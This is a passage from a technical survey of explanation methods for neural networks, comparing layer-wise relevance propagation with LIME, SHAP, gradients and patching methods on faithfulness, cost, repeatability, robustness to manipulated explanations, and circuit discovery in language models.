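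LRP's large lead over leave-one-out on long reviews may not extend to LIME or Kernel SHAP. Leave-one-out underestimates the importance of redundant words because it removes only one word at a time. LIME and Kernel SHAP can detect these words because they mask many at once, but they need many samples to do so in a review with hundreds of tokens.

### Question answering

*Always Keep Your Promises* tested LRP on two models that answer questions by marking a span of words in a passage. The highest-scoring token lay inside the correct answer in 93.7% of about 5,800 examples for RoBERTa-large and 95.1% for Flan-T5-large. These figures are close to the 94% that Achtibat and colleagues reported for the larger Flan-T5-XL.

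The test included no other explanation method for text, so it does not show whether LIME or SHAP would have done worse. High scores are also easier to get here than in the agreement tests. When the paper compared the top token with the model's own predicted answer, accuracy was 97.5% and 98.6%, but a method that marked the first word of the predicted answer would score 100% without examining the network. A harder test would measure whether a method identifies the words in the question or surrounding passage that led the model to choose that answer.

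*Always Keep Your Promises* also points out that the omission is mutual. A 2024 study by Machiraju and colleagues compared SHAP, LIME, gradients and attention maps on transformers but left out LRP. *Always Keep Your Promises* says LRP is absent from such studies because each new architecture has needed its own rules.

### Language models that read gene names

*Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues, 2026) extended the evidence to biology by explaining models that predict a cell's type from its gene activity. One family, Cell2Sentence, consists of ordinary language models trained further on cells written as text, with each cell represented by the names of its most active genes, listed from most to least active. The other family, scGPT, uses a token for each gene that combines its name with its activity level.

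Rezaei Jafari and colleagues first tested which explanation method was most faithful. They used the same kind of two-way deletion test as Achtibat and colleagues, with genes instead of tokens. Higher scores are better, and a negative score means the ranking is worse than random.

| Method | Cell2Sentence (Pythia-410M) | Cell2Sentence (Gemma2-2B) | scGPT Blood |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP with AttnLRP's attention rules | 1.283 | 0.945 | 5.140 |
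| LRP, constant attention weights | 1.198 | 1.085 | 4.948 |
| Attention rollout | 0.017 | −0.002 | 0.885 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.160 | 0.068 | −1.576 |
| Gradient times input | −0.600 | −0.121 | 0.268 |
| Random | 0.013 | 0.005 | −0.008 |

Both sets of LRP rules beat every other method on all three models. AttnLRP's rules did better on Pythia-410M and scGPT, while treating attention weights as constant did better on Gemma2-2B. This matches the agreement benchmark, where the best rule also depended on the model. LRP's lead over integrated gradients was small on Pythia-410M, but integrated gradients fell almost to the random level on Gemma2-2B and far below it on scGPT.

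The comparison did not include LIME or SHAP. Integrated gradients is related to SHAP but depends on gradients along a path, so its poor results do not imply that Kernel SHAP would fail.

The study then used LRP to check whether the models relied on marker genes, which biologists use to identify cell types. LRP ranked these genes far higher than a simple ranking by activity did. For 22 blood cell subtypes, LRP's results also agreed better with known markers when the model's prediction was correct. This is mainly evidence that the explanations are plausible, since lists of marker genes are incomplete and a model may use other informative genes.

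Gene order makes the Cell2Sentence results harder to interpret. Relevance was concentrated on genes near the start of the list, most strongly in Gemma2-2B. The model may favor early positions, or the most active genes, which are listed first, may be the most informative. Relevance scores alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

A single score per gene can also hide interactions between genes. Some closely related subtypes of T cell share marker genes, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used an extension of LRP to separate the relevance of these genes alone from their relevance in combination with the cell's other genes. The shared markers alone contributed almost nothing to the choice between two subtypes and were informative mainly in combination with other genes. LIME would not show this either, because it assigns each gene a single coefficient.

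The study's last experiment compared LRP directly with two simple perturbation-based methods, although not on a language model. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues simulated cells with 128 genes and a known network of gene regulation. They trained a model built on scGPT to predict the effects of altering one gene. One of the model's inputs marks the altered gene. LRP's scores for that input correlated strongly with the changes in output when the researchers removed it (rank correlation 0.81).

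For the activity of the altered gene itself, LRP's scores identified the genes it regulates slightly but significantly better than chance, whereas masking the gene did about as well as a randomly rewired network. But LRP did not recover whether the altered gene raised or lowered the activity of the others. When the researchers revealed only the regulatory links among the six genes that changed most, neither LRP nor the model's own predicted changes matched the real network significantly better than rewired ones. The scores picked out genes that responded strongly but did not separate direct targets from genes affected indirectly.

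## Cost, repeatability and resistance to manipulation

The cost of an explanation depends mainly on how many times the method runs the network.

### Passes per explanation

LRP needs one forward pass, which stores the activations, and one modified backward pass, which takes about as much compute as one or two forward passes. LIME and Kernel SHAP need a forward pass for every masked input. Kernel SHAP often fills in missing features from a background sample of real inputs, which means running every mask once per background input. Exact Shapley values require the model's output for all $2^n$ subsets of $n$ features.

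Suppose an image has 20 superpixels, a forward pass takes 10 milliseconds, a backward pass takes 20, and the network processes one input at a time:

| Method | Passes | Time |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0.03 seconds |
| LIME, 1,000 masks | 1,000 forward | 10 seconds |
| Kernel SHAP, 1,000 masks, one baseline | 1,000 forward | 10 seconds |
| Kernel SHAP, 1,000 masks, 100 background images | 100,000 forward | 17 minutes |
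| Exact Shapley values, one baseline | 1,048,576 forward | 2.9 hours |

With 100 superpixels, exact Shapley values would need about $10^{30}$ passes through the network. Graphics processors can run many masked inputs at once, so the measured gap in running time between LRP and LIME is usually smaller than their pass counts would imply.

*On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* reports that LIME took 28.63 seconds per explanation on satellite images, about 75 times as long as LRP, which took 0.38 seconds. The time also depends on the size of the network. In *SSplain* (2025), LIME took 27.86 seconds for an image of the retina and 0.21 seconds for a handwritten digit.

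Kernel SHAP can take longer than LIME even with fewer masks, because it evaluates each mask against every background row. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (2026) timed both methods on tabular data, where each input is a row of named features. LIME with 500 masks took 14.6 seconds per prediction, and Kernel SHAP with 64 masks and 32 background rows took 53.7 seconds. Those 64 masks require 2,048 model evaluations, about four times as many as LIME's, which roughly matches the difference in time. Across six datasets in *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (2025), Kernel SHAP took from 53 seconds to 12 hours to explain 1,000 predictions.

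*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) measured how long attribution methods took per movie review on Llama 3.1 8B. Gradient times input took 0.63 seconds and integrated gradients 6.45 seconds. Two methods that repeatedly replace tokens and rerun the model took 17.5 and 45.2 seconds. The comparison did not include LRP, LIME or SHAP. If the forward pass accounts for a third of the time for gradient times input, LIME with 1,000 masks would take about three and a half minutes per review without batching.

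LRP on a transformer can be nearly as fast as gradient times input because it can be implemented as a single backward pass with modified derivatives, as in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* and other work. Existing software is often slower. In the timings of *Always Keep Your Promises*, AttnLRP ran at a tenth of the speed of gradient times input on the image transformer ViT-B/16, and the LRP library Zennit ran at about a fifth of the speed of the plain gradient on VGG-16.

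Backward methods are also faster than perturbation when researchers explain a prediction by a model's internal components rather than its input tokens. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) compared a backward method with activation patching, which replaces internal activations and reruns the model. On one dataset of short prompts with Llama 3.1 8B, the backward method took 129 seconds and activation patching took 5,371.

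Backward methods have a memory disadvantage because they must keep activations from the forward pass until the backward pass has used them. LIME and Kernel SHAP can discard each layer's activations once the next layer has used them. In one test on ViT-B/16, AttnLRP's peak memory was 0.96 GB, while integrated gradients, as configured there, needed more than 12 GB.

### Access to the network

LRP uses a model's weights and activations, so it does not work on models available only through a website or API. LIME and Kernel SHAP work on such models, and also on models that are not neural networks.

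LRP also needs a propagation rule for every type of layer. AttnLRP's software supports a short list of models, including Llama 2 and 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2 and 3, BERT and GPT-2, and each requires a modified copy of its code. Supporting a new architecture requires more programming, and a mistake in one rule can distort the whole relevance map.

### DynamicLRP

*Always Keep Your Promises* introduced DynamicLRP in December 2025 to remove most of this work. To calculate gradients, deep learning software already records every elementary operation of the forward pass, such as an addition or a matrix multiplication, in a computation graph. DynamicLRP assigns rules to these operations instead of to whole layers. New architectures mostly combine the same operations in new ways, so 47 rules cover a wide range of models.

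The difficulty is that the graph stores only what the gradient needs. For an addition $c = a + b$, both derivatives are 1 whatever the inputs are, so the software does not store $a$ and $b$. LRP needs them to divide the relevance. The paper illustrates this with the rule

$$R_a = \frac{|a|}{|a| + |b|}\, R_c, \qquad R_b = \frac{|b|}{|a| + |b|}\, R_c$$

If $a = 3$, $b = -1$ and the relevance is 2, the shares are 1.5 and 0.5. This rule gives $b$ positive relevance even though $b$ lowered the sum, a defect that Bach and colleagues pointed out in 2015.

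When a value is missing, DynamicLRP creates a placeholder called a promise. The promise holds the relevance back while the program continues down the graph, recording each operation, until it finds a stored activation. The program then reruns the recorded operations forward from that activation to recover the missing value. Once it has all the missing inputs of the addition, it divides the relevance and applies the postponed rules to each share.

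Skip connections can cause a deadlock. Both inputs of the addition that ends one depend on the same earlier activation. The program normally processes an operation only after all its relevance has arrived, but the promise may need a value from that earlier operation, which cannot receive all its relevance until the promise is resolved. DynamicLRP avoids this by searching ahead for the value before any relevance reaches the operation.

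The 47 rules covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in 15 architectures, including Llama 3.2 1B, the speech recognizer Whisper, and Mamba, a language model without attention. Of the 25 operations without a rule, 24 were in Mamba. Coverage means only that the program can compute a relevance map. The paper tested the maps' faithfulness on four of the models.

Two of the four were the question-answering models described earlier. The other two were image networks, scored by the area between the curves for removing the least and the most relevant pixels first:

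| Network | Software | Area between curves | Iterations per second | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | DynamicLRP | 1.46 | 9.74 | 1.6 GB |
| ViT-B/16 | AttnLRP | 1.46 | 6.02 | 0.96 GB |
| VGG-16 | DynamicLRP | 1.77 | 21.79 | 2.3 GB |
| VGG-16 | Zennit | 1.69 | 29.41 | 1.4 GB |

The tie on ViT-B/16 is unsurprising because DynamicLRP was configured to behave like AttnLRP, with hand-chosen values of $\gamma$ and no relevance propagated through the softmax. Users of DynamicLRP therefore still have to choose the rules, even though they don't have to program them. On VGG-16, DynamicLRP was better than Zennit at finding pixels that could be removed harmlessly and slightly worse at finding the most important ones.

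### Running the same explanation twice

Once the propagation rules are fixed, LRP gives the same scores every time for the same model and input, apart from rounding. LIME and Kernel SHAP draw random samples, so their scores can change between runs.

In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) measured the repeatability of LIME on scanned invoices, budgets and forms. They repeated each explanation with new masks and calculated the rank correlation between runs.

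| Regions that LIME masks | Correlation between runs | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.432 | 0.073 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.792 | 0.089 |
| Boxes around pieces of text | 0.933 | 0.031 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.126 |

Using more masks or fewer regions made the explanations more repeatable, since the regression then had more data for each coefficient. The grid was the most repeatable of the four but had the worst deletion score, because its large cells mix relevant text with empty paper.

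The choice of regions also determined whether LIME revealed a known flaw in the dataset, identification codes that give away the document type. In a sample of 60 documents, LIME with text boxes ranked the code first in 15. With SLIC superpixels, the code was outside the top five in 10 of those 15, at an average rank of about 39. Running LIME again with new masks would not reliably reveal this problem, because the superpixels merge the small code with its surroundings.

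*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used SHAP to explain the same predictions five times, each time with a different sample of 100 background rows. On a credit dataset with 45,000 rows, the most important feature for a neural network differed in 42.9% of the pairs of runs. On two datasets with fewer than 1,000 rows each, the most important feature stayed the same in about 96% to 97% of runs. The credit dataset has ten features, and the budget of 1,024 masks was enough for all $2^{10}$ feature sets, so the disagreement must come mainly from the background rows.

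The scores changed little, but when several features have nearly equal scores, a small change can reorder them. This matters to a rejected loan applicant who sees only a list of the top reasons. High confidence in the prediction did not guarantee a stable ranking.

Replacing the random rows with cluster averages made SHAP much more repeatable, but moved its results away from the results from the full training data. For a decision tree on the credit data, the top three features found with cluster averages differed from the full-data result by more than a randomized benchmark in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for random rows. Fixing the random seed would also make the runs agree without making them more accurate.

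Other studies found less noise. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026), SHAP's scores were almost deterministic on two datasets. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reported a variance of 0.007 across repeated Kernel SHAP runs on the same model, compared with 0.145 across different models. TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for decision trees, had no variance. Hwang and colleagues found that retraining the model usually changed explanations more than rerunning SHAP did when datasets were small, but less when they were large.

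LRP's repeatability does not show which explanation is right. In the two-input network, the z+ rule and LRP-0 rank the inputs in opposite orders on every run, so a user can see the disagreement only by comparing rules.

### Explaining nearly identical inputs

A method can be perfectly repeatable and still give very different explanations for two inputs that look the same. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measured this with the largest ratio

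$$\frac{\|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|}{\|x - x'\|}$$

over inputs $x'$ close to $x$, where $\phi$ is the attribution. In the earlier network for $\max(x_1, x_2)$, the inputs $(2, 1.9)$ and $(1.9, 2)$ are about 0.14 apart. Between them, gradient times input moves all the relevance from one feature to the other, a ratio of 20, while the z+ rule's scores change only slightly, a ratio of 1.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compared LIME, SHAP, occlusion, LRP with the epsilon rule and three gradient-based methods on a network for handwritten digits. Small changes to the input affected all of them, but the perturbation-based methods were generally less stable, and LIME was especially sensitive. The search for the worst nearby input had only 40 steps for LIME and SHAP and 200 for the others, so the search may have understated how unstable LIME and SHAP are.

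However, a high ratio for LIME does not prove that the input change caused the difference in scores. LIME's scores also vary between runs on the same image, and dividing that random variation by a tiny distance gives a large number. LRP has no such noise, but its stability depends on the propagation rules and the network, as its uneven robustness ranks in LATEC suggest.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also question whether an explanation should be stable when the model itself is unstable. If a network responds to background noise, a person debugging it needs to see that.

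### Models that look innocent to LIME and SHAP

An explanation may also have to withstand deliberate deception. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, imagined a company that wants to deploy a biased classifier $f$ and a regulator who can query it but not inspect it. The company wraps the classifier in another function:

$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like real data} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

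where $\psi$ is a harmless model that uses a decoy feature. Real people get the biased decision, but most of the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP create go to the harmless model. To tell the two kinds of input apart, Slack and colleagues trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees, on real and perturbed examples.

The tests used data about criminal defendants (COMPAS), crime in US communities and German loan applicants. The biased classifiers used only race or, for the loans, only gender. The table shows how often the attack moved the top rank from the sensitive feature to the decoy. The last column shows how often the wrapped classifier built to fool SHAP matched the biased one's decisions on real data.

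| Dataset | LIME fooled | SHAP fooled | Same decisions in the SHAP attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | 80% |

In one COMPAS example, LIME's coefficient for race went from −0.42 to 0, and its coefficient for the decoy feature went from 0 to 0.42. The attack on LIME did not change any decisions on real data. The attack worked less well on SHAP, partly because SHAP's scores must sum to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction on the background data. With two decoys, the attack on SHAP removed race from first place in only 67% of COMPAS cases and 71% of Communities and Crime cases.

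The attack depends on recognizing the artificial inputs, so most defences make them more realistic or reduce the influence of unrealistic ones. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes two such proposals for LIME. One generates the samples with a neural network trained to imitate real data, and the other weights samples by their similarity to real data. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes another defence. An auditor can also use both LIME and SHAP, since the classifiers that Slack and colleagues built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP.

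Using realistic samples brings back the problem described earlier, in which SHAP credits a feature that the model ignores but that correlates with one it uses. An auditor could then wrongly conclude that a model uses race when it uses only a correlated feature.

LRP runs the network only on the real input, so this particular trick does not work against it. Slack and colleagues left open whether gradient-based methods have a similar weakness. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) argues that they do, because someone can train a model that gives the same outputs as the original on real data but has different gradients.

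For example, suppose two features are always equal in real data. The models $x_2$ and $10x_1 - 9x_2$ then give the same output for every real input. At $(1, 1)$, LRP-0 gives $(0, 1)$ for the first model and $(10, -9)$ for the second. Both attributions are correct for their models, but a company could choose whichever model had the more convenient explanation.

### Images altered to change the heatmap

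Backward explanations are also vulnerable to someone who leaves the model alone and changes the input. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, altered photographs so that their heatmaps matched a chosen target while the network's output stayed almost the same. Starting from a photograph $x$, they used a few thousand steps of gradient descent to find an altered photograph $x'$ that minimizes

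$$\|h(x') - h_{\text{target}}\|^2 + \lambda\, \|f(x') - f(x)\|^2$$

where $h$ is the heatmap, $f$ is the vector of outputs and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two goals. A photograph of a dog could in this way receive the heatmap of a cat, with changes that a person could hardly see.

The attack worked on all six methods tested, including LRP with the z+ rule, PatternAttribution and integrated gradients. The tests on VGG-16 used 100 altered photographs per method, and the alterations never changed the predicted class. Results were similar on three other networks. The tests did not include LIME or SHAP, so they do not show whether those methods resist this attack better.

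Dombrowski and colleagues traced the weakness to the sharp bends in a ReLU network's function. Inputs that give the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Where the surface bends sharply, a tiny step along it greatly changes the gradient without changing the output.

Their defence replaces each ReLU with a smooth function, called softplus, when computing the explanation:

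$$\text{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big)$$

A ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 as $z$ passes zero, while the slope of softplus with $\beta = 1$ rises only from 0.4975 to 0.5025 between $z = -0.01$ and $z = 0.01$. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that a smaller $\beta$ lowers the limit on how much the normalized gradient can change between nearby inputs with the same output. For LRP, the evidence is experimental. Lowering $\beta$ recovered the original heatmap from manipulated images.

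The smoothed explanation still needs only one forward and one backward pass. SmoothGrad, which averages explanations over 10 to 50 noisy copies of the input, gave similar protection but required more computation. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed heatmap directly, but Dombrowski and colleagues found this considerably harder. The drawback is that the heatmap describes a smoothed version of the network instead of the one that made the prediction.

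## Relevance for internal components and for whole datasets

LRP scores every neuron as it works back from the output to the input, so an explanation of the pixels also includes scores for all the layers in between. In the two-input network, for example, LRP-0 assigns relevance scores of 0 and 2 to the inputs and 3 and −1 to the hidden neurons. LIME and SHAP don't score hidden neurons when they mask inputs. They could mask neurons instead, but that requires access to the network and many more runs.

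A backward pass is also fast enough to repeat for a whole dataset. At the speeds assumed in the previous section, LRP explains 10,000 photographs in five minutes, while LIME takes more than a day.

### Clustering relevance maps

Someone who looks at a few dozen heatmaps can easily miss a shortcut that a model uses on only some images. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, automated part of the search for such shortcuts. They computed an LRP map for every image of a class, shrank the maps to a common size and clustered them by similarity. A person then needs to look at only a few images from each cluster.

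They applied this to the horse photographs in Pascal VOC. The classifier was a Fisher vector model, which summarizes small local patterns in an image and passes the summary to a linear classifier. LRP can explain this model with adapted rules. The relevance lay on the horse and rider in some groups, on the hurdles of a riding course in others, and on a photographer's caption in still others. The caption appeared in about a fifth of the horse photographs.

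Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed that the caption mattered by intervening on it in two ways. The classifier no longer recognized the horse when they erased the caption, and it predicted a horse when they pasted the caption onto a photograph of a car. As with the word "Posting" in the newsgroup classifier, test accuracy could not reveal the shortcut.

The clustering compares where relevance falls in the image. A caption that is always in the same place produces similar maps, but a shortcut whose position varies between photographs could be scattered over many groups.

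### Restricting the backward pass to chosen neurons

A relevance map sums contributions from many internal features without showing which feature each came from. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) separated these contributions in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*. Their method sets the relevance of all but a few chosen neurons in a layer to zero before continuing the backward pass. In the two-input network under LRP-0, keeping only the adding neuron gives its messages from the earlier example, $(2, 1)$, and keeping only the subtracting neuron gives $(-2, 1)$. The restricted maps therefore show two opposite effects of $x_1$ that cancel to zero in its ordinary score.

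In an image network, the chosen unit is usually a channel, a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern at different locations. The restricted map shows where the network used that pattern. To identify the pattern, Achtibat and colleagues collect the images in which the channel received the most relevance. Collecting the images that activate the channel most strongly is more common, but a channel can be very active without affecting the class being explained.

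Restricted maps have the same weaknesses as the propagation rule. For example, the z+ rule gives the subtracting neuron no relevance, but switching that neuron off would raise the output from 2 to 3. Finding this effect requires changing the neuron and running the network again.

### Activation patching and its approximations

Activation patching is a perturbation-based method applied inside the network. It uses two prompts. The first might be "After Tom and Mary went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", where the next word should be "Mary". The second, which serves as the baseline, exchanges the names, so the answer is "Tom". The experimenter runs the model on the first prompt, replaces one component's activation with its value from the second, and measures how much the logit difference between "Mary" and "Tom" changes.

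Activation patching needs a separate run for each component. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 32,491 connections between components, according to *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024). Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, instead estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. It multiplies the change in each activation by the gradient.

Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replaced the gradient with a coefficient from LRP. If $a_i$ are a component's activations on the first prompt and $a_i'$ those on the second, the two estimates are

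$$\hat c_{\text{AtP}} = \sum_i (a_i' - a_i)\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial a_i}, \qquad \hat c_{\text{RelP}} = \sum_i (a_i' - a_i)\, \rho_i, \qquad R_i = a_i\, \rho_i$$

where $L$ is the logit difference and $\rho_i$ is the relevance per unit of activation. RelP, short for relevance patching, needs the same number of passes as attribution patching.

In their main experiment, Jafari and colleagues used LRP-0 for linear layers and no special rule for attention, so these parts behave as they do under the gradient. The improvement comes from treating the standard deviation in layer normalization and part of each activation function as constant. For Qwen2 and Gemma2, they also halved the relevance passing through multiplications in the feed-forward networks.

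The earlier normalization example illustrates how the first of these changes helps. Layer normalization maps $(3, 1)$ to $(1, -1)$. Suppose we replace the input vector and want to predict the change in the first output:

| New vector | True change | Attribution patching | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| (5, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The gradient is nearly zero here, so attribution patching misses the effect of swapping the two entries. RelP predicts this effect exactly, but wrongly predicts an effect when only the spread of the entries changes. Swapping two names in a prompt is probably more like swapping the entries than changing their spread, which would favor RelP.

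Jafari and colleagues tested both estimates on 100 pairs of prompts like the one about Tom and Mary. The table shows each estimate's correlation with true activation patching, listing attribution patching first and RelP second. The residual stream is the running sum to which every attention and feed-forward block adds its output.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | Feed-forward outputs |
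|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.20, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.67, 0.88 | 0.96, 0.98 | 0.55, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74, 0.85 | 0.46, 0.97 | 0.01, 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73, 0.90 | 0.98, 0.99 | 0.51, 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70, 0.87 | 0.88, 0.90 | 0.50, 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68, 0.92 | 0.93, 0.97 | 0.72, 0.98 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.57 | 0.47, 0.62 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39, 0.77 | 0.94, 0.96 | 0.91, 0.95 |

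RelP had the higher correlation in 23 of the 24 comparisons. It helped most on feed-forward outputs and the residual stream, and usually little on attention outputs. Its correlations were much lower on Qwen2-7B, the largest model, than on Qwen2-0.5B. This is a concern for using RelP on large models, although two models are too few to establish that size is the cause. The estimated effects can also be the wrong size despite a high correlation, since estimates that were all double the true effects would still have a correlation of 1.

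### Finding circuits

One use of such scores is to find a circuit, a small set of components that is enough to produce a particular behavior. Jafari and colleagues tested circuits by replacing every component outside the circuit with its average activation. With $L(C)$ for the result when only the circuit works normally, $L(M)$ for the full model and $L(\emptyset)$ for the model with everything averaged, the circuit's faithfulness is

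$$\frac{L(C) - L(\emptyset)}{L(M) - L(\emptyset)}$$

Because this test intervenes on the model, it directly checks whether the selected components are sufficient. For subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, circuits chosen by RelP were about as faithful as those chosen by integrated gradients, which needed ten steps. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance. These features came from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few parts that are easier to interpret. Explaining half of the performance with individual neurons instead took about 1,500 of them.

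In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) scored the neuron activations inside each feed-forward network of Llama 3.1 8B, before the network's last matrix mixes them. This alone made their circuits about 100 times smaller than scoring the network's outputs did. When they used RelP to choose the neurons, about 200 were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness on subject-verb agreement. RelP did better than integrated gradients in almost all settings.

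Arora and colleagues also traced how the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They used RelP to select 257 neurons, picked 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted these into six groups. Multiplying a group's activations by a factor changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name capitals of other states. Intervening on a single neuron from the "say a capital" group could change the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions. These interventions confirm that the neurons matter, but the researchers chose both the neurons and the factors by hand. Equally strong changes to random neurons would be a useful control.

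RelP can also provide a shortlist for slower tests. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) used RelP to find candidate neurons in Pythia-1B, then used causal tests to select the final circuit. All 18 neurons in that circuit were among RelP's top 35.

### Layer-wise target propagation

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* scores components without a second prompt. It starts with the vector that converts the model's final state into the logit of the target word and carries this vector backward through the network. In attention heads, it gives half the weight to the path through the values and a quarter each to the paths through the queries and keys. Its treatment of softmax comes from AttnLRP.

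The paper tested the relevance scores by setting components of Llama 3.1 8B to zero. One test removed the highest-ranked attention heads and neurons, and the other kept only those. On factual sentences, relevance had a combined score of 123.5, compared with 81.4 for attribution patching and 92.8 for ranking attention heads by the size of their activations. Combined scores can exceed 100 because removing components that oppose the correct word can raise its probability above the original level. On prompts with two names, ranking attention heads by activation size did better than relevance, scoring 92.9 against 86.9.

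Across all 1,024 attention heads and 200 prompts, the method's scores had a correlation of 0.80 with those from exact activation patching, and the two methods shared 14 of their top 20 heads. The rank correlation was 0.91 among heads with an appreciable effect but only 0.39 among all heads. The method therefore finds most of the important heads, but its ranking of the rest is unreliable. The experiments did not include RelP, so they do not show whether RelP or this method approximates activation patching better.

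### When one backward pass is not enough

RelP and layer-wise target propagation both assume that a component's effect is proportional to the change in its activation. Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, tested how well this assumption works for choosing neurons to change. They used gradients modified by LRP rules to select 64 neurons in the attention heads, then shifted their activations to try to make models perform tasks such as translating a word into French without examples in the prompt.

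The six averages, for two types of task on three models, give mixed support for LRP. The modified gradient raised accuracy relative to the plain gradient in three cases and lowered it in the other three, with changes from −6 to +17 percentage points. Some of the 16 highest-ranked neurons for translation in Llama 3.2 3B lowered the logit of the correct word.

Average accuracy was between 1% and 28% without intervention, and repeatedly adjusting the selection of neurons and the size of the shifts raised it to between 86% and 98%. The neurons in the final selection clearly affected the model, but LRP supplied only the starting point.

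### Language-specific neurons

In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) looked for neurons in Llama 2 7B that matter for one particular language. They used AttnLRP to score neurons in the feed-forward networks on many texts. For each language, they selected neurons whose relevance was concentrated in rare, extreme values for that language but not for the others. They set these neurons to zero and gave the model multiple-choice tests in three languages. As a control, they masked the same number of random neurons.

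| Neurons masked | English test | Chinese test | Vietnamese test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.458 | 0.347 | 0.372 |
| English | 0.348 | 0.280 | 0.281 |
| Vietnamese | 0.352 | 0.282 | 0.223 |
| Chinese | 0.437 | 0.331 | 0.334 |
| Random, as many as English | 0.425 | 0.318 | 0.368 |
| Random, as many as Vietnamese | 0.449 | 0.327 | 0.360 |
| Random, as many as Chinese | 0.438 | 0.317 | 0.360 |

Masking the English and Vietnamese sets did far more damage than masking random neurons, which confirmed that the two sets matter. Masking neurons chosen by an older method, which selects them by how often they are active, had almost no effect.

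The evidence that the neurons are language-specific is weaker. Masking the English set lowered the English and Vietnamese scores by about a quarter each. Masking the Chinese set hurt Chinese less than masking random neurons did. Only the Vietnamese set was selective: masking it lowered the Vietnamese score by 40% and the English score by 23%. It was more selective in the chat version of the model, where masking the same neurons lowered the Vietnamese score from 0.407 to 0.287 and the English score only from 0.472 to 0.443.

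### Changing relevance while a model writes

*Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* uses relevance to change a model's answers. Models that accept images sometimes describe objects that are not in the image, possibly because they rely too much on the text. The paper's method is called LIME but is unrelated to the perturbation-based method of the same name.

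Before the model writes each word, the method computes the relevance $R_i$ of every input token with AttnLRP. It then makes small adjustments to the keys and values in the attention heads to reduce

$$-\frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{i \in P} \log \frac{e^{R_i/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{R_k/\tau}} + \lambda D$$

where $P$ is the set of image tokens, the sum over $k$ includes all image and text tokens, and $\tau$ and $\lambda$ are constants. The first term falls as relevance moves from the text to the image. The second penalizes $D$, the change in the model's probabilities for the next word. After each word, the method discards the adjustments.

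With seven adjustment steps per word, LLaVA-1.5-7B became about nine times slower. Its average accuracy on questions about whether an object is in a photograph rose from 79.8% to 87.9%. When it described photographs, the share of sentences with an invented object fell from 52% to 42.7%, but the share of objects in the photographs that it mentioned also fell, from 75.2% to 72%.

To check whether relevance was responsible, *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* varied which tokens the adjustments favored, using questions about objects that were present:

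| Target of the adjustments | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No adjustments | 83.24% |
| More relevance for random tokens | 83.35% |
| More relevance for all image tokens | 90.44% |
| More relevance for the object's region | 92.12% |
| Less relevance for all image tokens | 82.65% |
| Less relevance for the object's region | 79.82% |

The order of the results, especially the drop when the object's own region lost relevance, supports a causal link. However, the correct answer to all these questions was "yes", so an adjustment that only made the model answer "yes" more often would also raise accuracy. The model also improved on the full test, which includes absent objects, so a bias toward "yes" is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

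The random control is harder to interpret. The random set was as large as the set of image tokens. LLaVA-1.5 represents a photograph by 576 tokens, far more than a short question contains, so the random set must have consisted mostly of image tokens, and it is surprising that favoring it had almost no effect. The adjustments also change the model's internal state as well as the relevance scores. The experiment confirms that adjustments guided by relevance can change answers, but not that the original relevance maps were faithful.
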